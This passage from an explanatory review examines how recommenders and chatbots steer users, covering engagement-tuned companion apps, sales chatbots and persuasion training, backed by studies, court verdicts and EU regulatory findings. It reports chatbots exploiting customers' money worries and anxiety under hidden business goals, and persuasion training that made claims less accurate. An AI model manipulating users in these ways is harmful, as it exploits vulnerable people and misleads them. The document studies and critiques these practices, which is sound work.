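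Nobody outside these companies knows whether the apps learned the tactics from a reward, copied them from fiction in their training data or followed instructions. At least one company, Chai Research, which runs one of the six apps, has selected replies for engagement. Robert Irvine and colleagues there described the method in 2023. They trained a second model to predict which replies would keep a user talking, then had the chatbot write several replies and send the one that scored highest. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70%, and over 30% more users came back. This reward therefore works on real people, but some of the increase may have come from the conversations being better.

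*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a study of how users perceive manipulative design in chatbots, puts tactics that prolong or repeat use in a separate category from those that distort beliefs or decisions. The distinction is useful because a companion chatbot's reply to a goodbye may take up an hour of the user's time without saying anything false or recommending anything.

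### Chatbots told to sell

A business that puts a chatbot on its website can make it serve the business's goals without training it, by adding a sentence to its hidden instructions. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, such instructions were enough to make most people choose a sponsored book.

That trial couldn't show whether rewarding sales would have taught a chatbot the same behaviour. The difference between training and instructions also matters for remedies. If the goal is written in the instructions, a regulator who obtains them can read it, and the company can delete it. If the model learned the goal in training, there is no such text to read or delete, and the company itself may not know what the model has learned.

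*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 15 models follow such instructions. In one of its 540 invented situations, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. When given no goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as a reason.

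For each situation, the researchers first found which of two options a model preferred, then gave it the goal of promoting the other. Fourteen of the 15 models followed the instruction, to varying degrees. The nine open models promoted the less favoured option in 14% of replies without this goal and 54% with it. Three Gemini models did so in about 90% of replies with the goal. GPT-6.1-sol did so in no more than 2.1% of replies under any instruction, so a capable model can be very resistant to such goals.

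To measure whether models targeted vulnerable customers, the study compared messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." Replies can use either sentence as a sales argument, so only the difference between the two counts as targeting. For example, if a goal raised the share of replies that used the sentence from 2% to 20% for poor customers and from 2% to 10% for the others, the targeting effect would be $18 - 8 = 10$ percentage points. In the open models, the effect was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for anxiety. It was −3.4 points for customers who said they didn't understand the subject, so they weren't targeted in this way.

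The newer Gemini model in the study showed the largest effects, about 20 points for both anxiety and money. GPT-5.4-mini often promoted the goal but was less likely to exploit money worries than to use the opposite statement. A model's ability alone therefore doesn't determine whether it will exploit people's weaknesses, and the way its developer trains it probably matters more.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could detect the exploitation from the conversation alone. Their best detector separated exploitative sales talk from other sales talk with 83% accuracy, and could still separate them when the chatbot was instructed to hide its goal. But when the goal was hidden, the detector was little better than chance at identifying whether a goal had come from the business, unless it had been trained on similar examples. An auditor could therefore show that a customer had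 received exploitative advice, but not who was responsible.

The study used invented customers and only one reply per conversation. Language models labelled the results, although people checked a sample. Because nobody had to make a decision, the study measures what chatbots write but not whether it influences people's decisions.

Advertising gives companies a lawful reason to want their chatbots to influence users. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, labeled and kept separate from its answers. The advertisements can earn money without affecting the chatbot's advice as long as that separation holds. But if a company rewarded its model for clicks on advertisements, the model could learn to give advice that leads to more clicks, even if no one instructed it to.

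### Training for persuasion

A few studies have directly rewarded chatbots for success with real people. In "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people. In one method, a second model learned from earlier conversations which replies changed people's minds, and the chatbot sent the reply with the highest predicted effect. Training methods of this kind raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions to the chatbot raised it by up to 27%. Adapting the arguments to the individual had much less effect.

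The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of information. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, even though nobody had asked for falsehoods. If a reply with many factual claims persuades people and they don't check the claims, it earns the same reward for persuasion whether the claims are true or invented.

In "AI systems out-persuade expert humans", a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result partly answers the objection that chatbots persuade people only when nothing is at stake.

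It is still evidence about ability, but a company would have to give a chatbot that goal, by reward or instruction, before the ability became a problem. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues measure how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from how well it succeeds. A model trained on approval might flatter people constantly but change their minds very little, and a charity's chatbot could be both highly persuasive and honest.

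### When the shopper is a program

A software agent can also be the target of influence. If a person sends one to do the shopping, sellers have a reason to influence it. The agent doesn't get tired, but it relies on its own rules of thumb, learned from human text and from training.

Frey and Ethayarajh use the term "mecha-nudges" for changes that influence these agents without making things materially worse for human readers. In the Etsy listings they studied, the text predicted a shopping agent's choices better after ChatGPT's release. Its score rose from 0.645 to 0.788 bits, where one bit means perfect prediction of a yes-or-no choice with equal odds. This means the typical probability that a prediction model gave to the right answer rose from roughly 78% to 86%.

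The timing fits the idea that sellers were adapting. The measure was flat before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, jumped after it, then declined. It rose again from late 2024, when ChatGPT gained a search function that could read current listings. Two checks make simpler explanations less likely. Having a language model rewrite old listings raised the measure by only 0.018, so the growing use of AI to write listings probably doesn't explain the change. Descriptions of medicines, which follow strict templates, showed no change.

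After ChatGPT's release, but not before, listings that were more predictable to the machine had more customer reviews, which the study uses as a rough proxy for sales. Each additional bit of predictability was associated with 82% more reviews, but only 15.5% more after controlling for the seller and the listing's age, so those two factors accounted for most of the association. The "shopping agent" was a language model judging listings one at a time, and no purchases took place. Sellers may have been copying successful competitors rather than writing for machines.

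Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, ran a randomised experiment to test whether software agents can themselves be nudged. They built an online grocery shop and sent 3,600 agents to buy six products each, choosing between two versions of every product. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and operated the web page much as a person would. In some shops, one version was already selected. In others, one version was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. Each version was the nudged one half the time, so agents unaffected by the nudge should have picked the nudged version in 50% of cases.

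| Shop | Chose the nudged product, without reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| One product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| "Highest customer satisfaction" label | 96% | 98% |

These effects are large, and Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents were more responsive than people had been in the experiment the shop was based on. On average, reasoning at length before acting weakened the effect of defaults but slightly strengthened the effect of the label, though models differed widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it. GPT-5.4-mini followed the label 91% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it.

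Following the label was not clearly a mistake. The imaginary user wanted ingredients for a meal and expressed no preference about brand, price or anything else. If two loaves otherwise look equally good, it is sensible to choose the one with more satisfied customers, and an agent that reasons more should be more likely to do so. Keeping the default also did this user no harm that the experiment could measure. A stricter test would give the agent a budget or a dietary need and put the label on a product that doesn't meet it.

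Real users are at risk because a seller can put such a label on anything. Thousands of shopping agents may run on the same model, so a label that works on one will probably work on most of the others, whereas people differ in what sways them. Halimeh and colleagues suggest having the agent check each important purchase against the user's stated criteria before paying, which can help only if the user has stated some.

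## Evidence from systems in use: browsing records, surveys and legal findings

Most people who use these agents never take part in an experiment, but companies log what they click on, researchers ask them how they feel about using the agents, and courts and regulators can demand internal documents. This evidence can cover years instead of weeks. It also includes children, whom researchers couldn't ethically expose to a feed they expected to do harm. It is weaker at showing cause, because nobody randomly assigned what each person saw.

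### Click records and political news

Burr and colleagues describe a 2012 study of BBC readers, by Elena Hensinger, Ilias Flaounas and Nello Cristianini, in which a program compared each outlet's most-clicked stories with less popular ones from the same section on the same day. This comparison rules out some other explanations for a difference in clicks, such as a busy news day. The program could then predict better than chance which of two new articles would get more clicks.

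Pairing articles this way doesn't control for their order within the section, which also affects clicks. The ranking that put three tabloids above the BBC shows only which outlets' stories look most like the ones BBC readers click on. Still, an agent that used the same score to choose stories would probably move the BBC's front page towards tabloid style, whether or not its readers approved.

Researchers also used such records to look for "filter bubbles", the activist Eli Pariser's term for feeds that have narrowed to match a person's past behaviour. In 2015, Eytan Bakshy and two colleagues at Facebook published a study of 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics in their profiles. They compared the news that users' friends shared with what the feed displayed and what users clicked on. Facebook's ranking reduced stories from the opposing political side by about 5% for conservatives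 and 8% for liberals. Users' own choices of what to click reduced them by a further 17% for conservatives and 6% for liberals.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's choice of friends limited their exposure to opposing views most, and that the power to see such views lay "first and foremost with individuals". Their figures support this better for conservatives than for liberals, since ranking reduced liberals' exposure slightly more than their own choices about what to click did. The effects of ranking and choice are also hard to separate, because the ranking had learned from users' earlier clicks, and users clicked partly on whatever it had put first.

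A 2016 study by Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao used the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. News that people found through social media or search engines was more politically divided than news they went to directly, but it also included more from the side they usually avoided. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose that, on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), someone reads ten articles at −1 by going directly to a newspaper, and seven at −3 and three at 1 through social media. The social media articles are further left on average, at −1.8, but three of them are from the right, compared with none from the newspaper. However, most of the reading in the study came from people visiting their favourite outlets directly.

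In 2017, Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro combined nine measures of polarisation from surveys of American voters. They found that polarisation had grown more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, who used the internet much more. Burr and colleagues cite the paper when they suggest that these technologies may contribute to polarisation, but its main finding is evidence against that. It doesn't rule out an indirect effect, though. If politicians and television channels copy whatever does well online, older people could become more polarised without using social media.

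### Whether the agent leads or follows

Suppose a log shows a viewer watching 2 cycling videos in January and 40 in June, while cycling's share of their recommendations rises at the same pace. The viewer may have bought a bicycle and the recommender may have adjusted to their new interest, or the recommendations may have created the interest.

Checking whether the recommendation or the interest came first doesn't settle whether the recommendation caused the interest, because recommenders predict what viewers will want. If people with similar histories took up cycling, the recommender may offer a viewer cycling videos a week before that viewer first searches for a bicycle. The recommendation then comes first in the log even if the viewer would have taken up cycling anyway. The log doesn't show what the viewer would have watched without the recommendations.

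Auditors of recommendation systems use "sock puppets", automated accounts that follow a script. In 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues published an audit of YouTube in which such accounts first replayed the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then watched what those people had watched next, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos on average, and the difference was greatest for the most partisan histories. When an account switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos.

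Another audit, published by Muhammad Haroon and colleagues in 2023, was less reassuring. It used 100,000 sock puppet accounts and found that YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics. Channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, made up at most 2.5% of recommendations, but over a third of the accounts encountered at least one.

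Annie Chen and colleagues collected browsing data from 1,181 Americans in 2020 to study who watched extremist channels on YouTube. A small group, most of whom already held strong racial or gender resentments, accounted for most of the viewing. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, while people who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for the channels. This is fairly good evidence that YouTube wasn't drawing large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremism by 2020, but we can infer little from it about the period before YouTube changed its recommender in 2019.

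Audits have found that TikTok's recommendations respond strongly to what an account watches. For a 2023 report, Amnesty International and its partners set up accounts posing as 13-year-olds, some of which lingered on videos about mental health. After five or six hours, almost half the videos in those accounts' feeds were about mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times the share for accounts that had shown no such interest. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues audited TikTok during the 2024 American election campaign and found that accounts that had watched Republican content got about 11.8% more recommendations from their own side than accounts that had watched Democratic content. Differences in the videos' popularity didn't fully explain the gap.

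A sock puppet account has no preferences of its own, so it can isolate the algorithm's effect, but it also has no preferences for the algorithm to change. It can show what a feed offers someone who lingers on sad videos, but not how many teenagers linger on them or how watching them for a year affects a teenager. These audits therefore can't test Burr and colleagues' claim that long interaction changes desires.

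### Surveys of regret and stated wishes

Asking people is a simpler way to find out whether they want what they click on. Burr and colleagues cite figures from Time Well Spent, a campaign for less distracting technology, and Moment, an app that tracks phone use. In this data, people used Facebook for an average of 59 minutes a day, and 64% regretted it. People also tended to spend the most time on the apps they regretted most.

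The sample is a serious problem, because people who worry about their phone use have the most reason to install an app that tracks it. Suppose only 30% of all Facebook users regret their use, but they are four times as likely as the others to install the tracker. The share of regretful users in the tracker's data would then be

$$\frac{0.3 \times 4}{0.3 \times 4 + 0.7} \approx 63\%$$

So even with a figure of 64%, well under half of all users may feel regret. But the survey does show that many people keep using something they regret using, which is hard to explain if behaviour always reveals what people want.

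In a study published in 2025, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues used real money to measure how much American students valued four weeks of TikTok. The students wanted $59 on average to give it up if other students kept using it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to give it up. Some of them seem to find TikTok worth using only because everyone else is there, so weakness of will isn't the only reason people use apps they would rather be without. An agent that learned from these students' clicks could not learn that they would prefer a world without TikTok.

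Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants said they wanted high-quality information from news, but when they then responded to a mock-up of social media, they often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considers unreliable.

The final sample was only 20 people, and Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded anyone who showed no gap between stated wishes and behaviour. Their recruitment figures still allow a rough estimate of how common the gap was. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 showed it. But this was a small group of paid volunteers who spent over six hours a week on research tasks. The measure is also imperfect, since an unreliable site can publish an accurate story.

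The interviews are more useful for understanding what people mean when they ask for something better. Participants designed a news feed for an imaginary person. They chose more reliable sources than a feed designed for engagement would, and considered the result more satisfying. They also kept some entertaining posts and posts that suited the person's interests, and took the person's social life into account. Participants mostly blamed the platforms' algorithms for the gap in their own behaviour. That shows how they understood the gap, but 20 interviews can't establish its cause.

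### Whether heavy use is addiction

People who regret hours of scrolling often say they are addicted, and some designers of these products have encouraged that description. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said in 2017 that the company's founders had understood they were "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology", and described giving users a "little dopamine hit". His remarks are useful evidence of what the designers were trying to do, but much weaker evidence about biology, because dopamine plays a part in the response to many ordinary rewards.

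The American Society of Addiction Medicine defined addiction in 2011 as a chronic disease of the brain circuits that handle reward, motivation and memory. Under that definition, long hours of use alone don't amount to addiction. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder, a diagnosis for people who lose control over their gaming, put it ahead of other interests and continue despite harm, normally for at least a year. The classification has no equivalent diagnosis for social media. Supporters of adding one cite users who show the same loss of control, and notifications that reward users as unpredictably as a slot machine.

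Sceptics reply that the questionnaires classify people as addicted too easily. In a deliberately absurd study published in 2020, Liam Satchell and colleagues took questions from popular scales of social media addiction and replaced social media with spending time with friends. By the usual scoring methods, 69% of their 807 participants counted as addicted to their friends. Asking whether someone often thinks about an activity, or feels bad when they can't do it, can't distinguish an illness from a strong attachment.

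People's own descriptions may be exaggerated too. In 2025, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood reported that 18% of a sample of American Instagram users agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms suggesting they were at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think most heavy use is habit, and found that encouraging people to think of it as addiction made them feel less in control. Hunt Allcott and colleagues measured habit formation by paying people to cut back, but their finding fits either view, since addictions also involve habits.

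*Addictive online design* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses "addictive" to describe designs that aim to capture attention and maximise engagement. It treats problematic use as a possible result of such designs, and includes points of debate and gaps in the evidence. This separates a design's aim from its effect on users, which people often confuse. A feature can be addictive in design even if few of its users have an illness, much as a casino can design a machine to keep people playing although most go home after an hour.

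Burr and colleagues' worry doesn't depend on a diagnosis either. An agent that gets people to spend 20 more minutes a day than they want to has found a weakness, even if no doctor would call them ill. The diagnosis matters more to courts and regulators, who have to decide whether a company has caused serious harm.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, identified in court papers as K.G.M. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 or 11 (reports differ). She testified that she spent all day on social media and got an emotional "rush" from likes and notifications, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. She said this had contributed to depression, a distorted view of her body and suicidal thoughts.

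The jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing and running their services. It also found that they knew of possible harm to minors but failed to warn users adequately. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation. It added $3 million in punitive damages because it found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". Meta's 70% share of the total is $4.2 million and Google's share is $1.8 million. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial.

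The jury saw internal documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers, according to KIOS's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). One reads "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. These documents provide evidence of the company's aims, which browsing records can't reveal. But the high return rate doesn't show that the children were worse off, because any popular product would have one.

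Both companies rejected the verdict. Meta said teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would also appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

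A jury in a case like this decides a different question from the one a scientific study would test. Jurors in a Californian civil case decide whether negligence is more likely than not. Only nine of the twelve have to agree, and this jury wasn't unanimous. The jurors had to find that negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which leaves room for other causes, such as family troubles or bullying. They also had to reach a decision about one person from the evidence presented, whereas a researcher would want to compare many similar children with and without the apps, and could conclude that nobody knows yet.

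The case also provides only limited evidence about learning agents. A provision of US law, Section 230, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design, especially autoplay and "infinite scroll", a feed that never ends. People at the companies chose these features, which work in much the same way for everyone. The complaint also covered recommendation algorithms, but the verdict doesn't separate their effect from that of the fixed features. The case matters mainly because thousands of similar lawsuits are waiting, and lawyers on both sides will use the verdict to judge what a settlement is worth.

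A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case after finding that the company had misled consumers about how safe its platforms were. This was a finding of deception in the ordinary sense, but it concerned what the company said about its product, not how the software presented items in the feed. Meta said it would appeal.

### The European Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta

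The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act, has looked more closely at how recommenders work. The Act is an EU law whose strictest duties apply to very large platforms. As Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Article 34 requires platforms to carefully assess the risks that their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. In 2026, the Commission issued several preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta had failed to meet these duties. Such findings are formal accusations, and the company can examine the evidence and reply. Only a final decision can bring a fine, which can be up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual revenue.

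The first, on 6 February, concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had ignored warning signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also said that users could easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and that parents needed time and skill to use the parental controls. It wanted TikTok to introduce effective breaks, phase out infinite scroll and change the recommender. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

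In July, the European Commission made similar accusations against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It wanted Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026). That article questions the legal basis and purpose of such announcements. The investigation had begun in May 2024, and PPC Land noted that Meta could defend itself before any final decision.

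The case most relevant to Burr and colleagues' framework came on 6 November and concerns the recommender behind TikTok's "For You" feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a positive feedback loop, in which the more a person interacts with one type of content, the more of it they see. Its examples are videos about sadness, isolation and body image. Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). One video about what somebody eats in a day may be harmless, but the Commission is concerned about hundreds of them in a row.

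With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, the investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and studied internal documents. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed didn't work, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" eventually stopped having an effect. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* adds that the recommender prioritised watch time over what people said they wanted to see less of. If this is right, the recommender overrode wishes that users had expressed to TikTok. This would be a clearer case of learning what people can't resist than the BBC study, where nobody asked readers what they wanted.

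Outsiders can't easily check the finding because the Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users directly control what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Independent auditors could still use their own accounts to test the finding about the "not interested" button. The claim that repetition damages mental health is harder to test, and 20,000 videos can't establish it, because they show only what the feed contained. But the law requires platforms to assess and reduce risks, so the Commission can find a breach without proving that the feed made any particular person ill.

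TikTok may hold better evidence. According to a Bloomberg report on an internal review, described by Martin, TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group without changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after the feed had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. We can't tell from his death what the missing safeguards would have done. But if TikTok assigned people to the group at random, comparing them with other users would measure the safeguards' effect far better than any browsing record could. The comparison also raises the question of consent, as Facebook's emotion experiment did.

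### Which kinds of influence the law covers

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct ban on manipulation by software. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

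Because an effect is enough, a company can't escape just by saying it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply to an agent that found a trick by trial and error. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission accepts that a system might learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The requirement of significant harm probably excludes far more cases. A chatbot that encourages a vulnerable user's drug habit could meet it, but a feed that wastes half an hour of millions of people's time every evening almost certainly doesn't.

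The Digital Services Act has a lower threshold. Platforms may not design their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely, although this rule doesn't apply where EU consumer or privacy law already covers the practice. Very large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. The profiled version is still the default, so users have to find the other one and choose it.

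New York and California passed laws against "addictive feeds" for minors in 2024. Both laws broadly require a parent's consent before a platform shows a child a feed that ranks other users' posts using data about that child. A federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law in 2025.

To illustrate the differences, suppose the invented news site has grown into a very large video platform that automatically plays video B, which earns it more than the article the visitor would have preferred.

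| Law | What an authority must show | Autoplaying video B |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | a manipulative or deceptive technique that distorts a decision, with significant harm likely | probably allowed, since one wasted video does little harm |
| Digital Services Act, interface rule | a design that deceives, manipulates or seriously impairs free choice | disputed, since the visitor can stop the video |
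| Digital Services Act, risk duties | poor assessment or reduction of risks, including risks to well-being | a possible breach if autoplay encourages compulsive use |
| New York and California feed laws | a personalised feed for a minor without a parent's consent | allowed for adults, and for minors if the choice of B doesn't depend on data about them |

None of these laws prohibits trading as such. Deception is the easiest of the four kinds of influence to regulate, because consumer law already prohibits misleading claims. Competition law may apply when a platform removes or buries options, as it did when Google demoted rival shopping sites, but it protects competition, so a breach doesn't depend on whether each user got the best result. Nudges are mostly legal unless they become manipulative or contribute to a larger risk. Lasting changes in what people believe or want fit the risk duties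 most closely, because those duties cover the whole pattern of use rather than single decisions.

The American feed laws regulate feeds based on the data they use, not what they are designed to maximise. A feed that used a child's history to help them stop watching at bedtime would need a parent's consent, while one that showed every child the same most-clicked videos would not. Martin reports that a European proposal from September 2026, the KIDS Act, would instead prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement to choose what children see. That comes closer to addressing the problem Burr and colleagues identified, but "solely" leaves a large loophole. A feed that gave viewing time 95% of the weight and a child's stated wishes 5% wouldn't rely solely on engagement, but it could still recommend almost the same videos as one that did.
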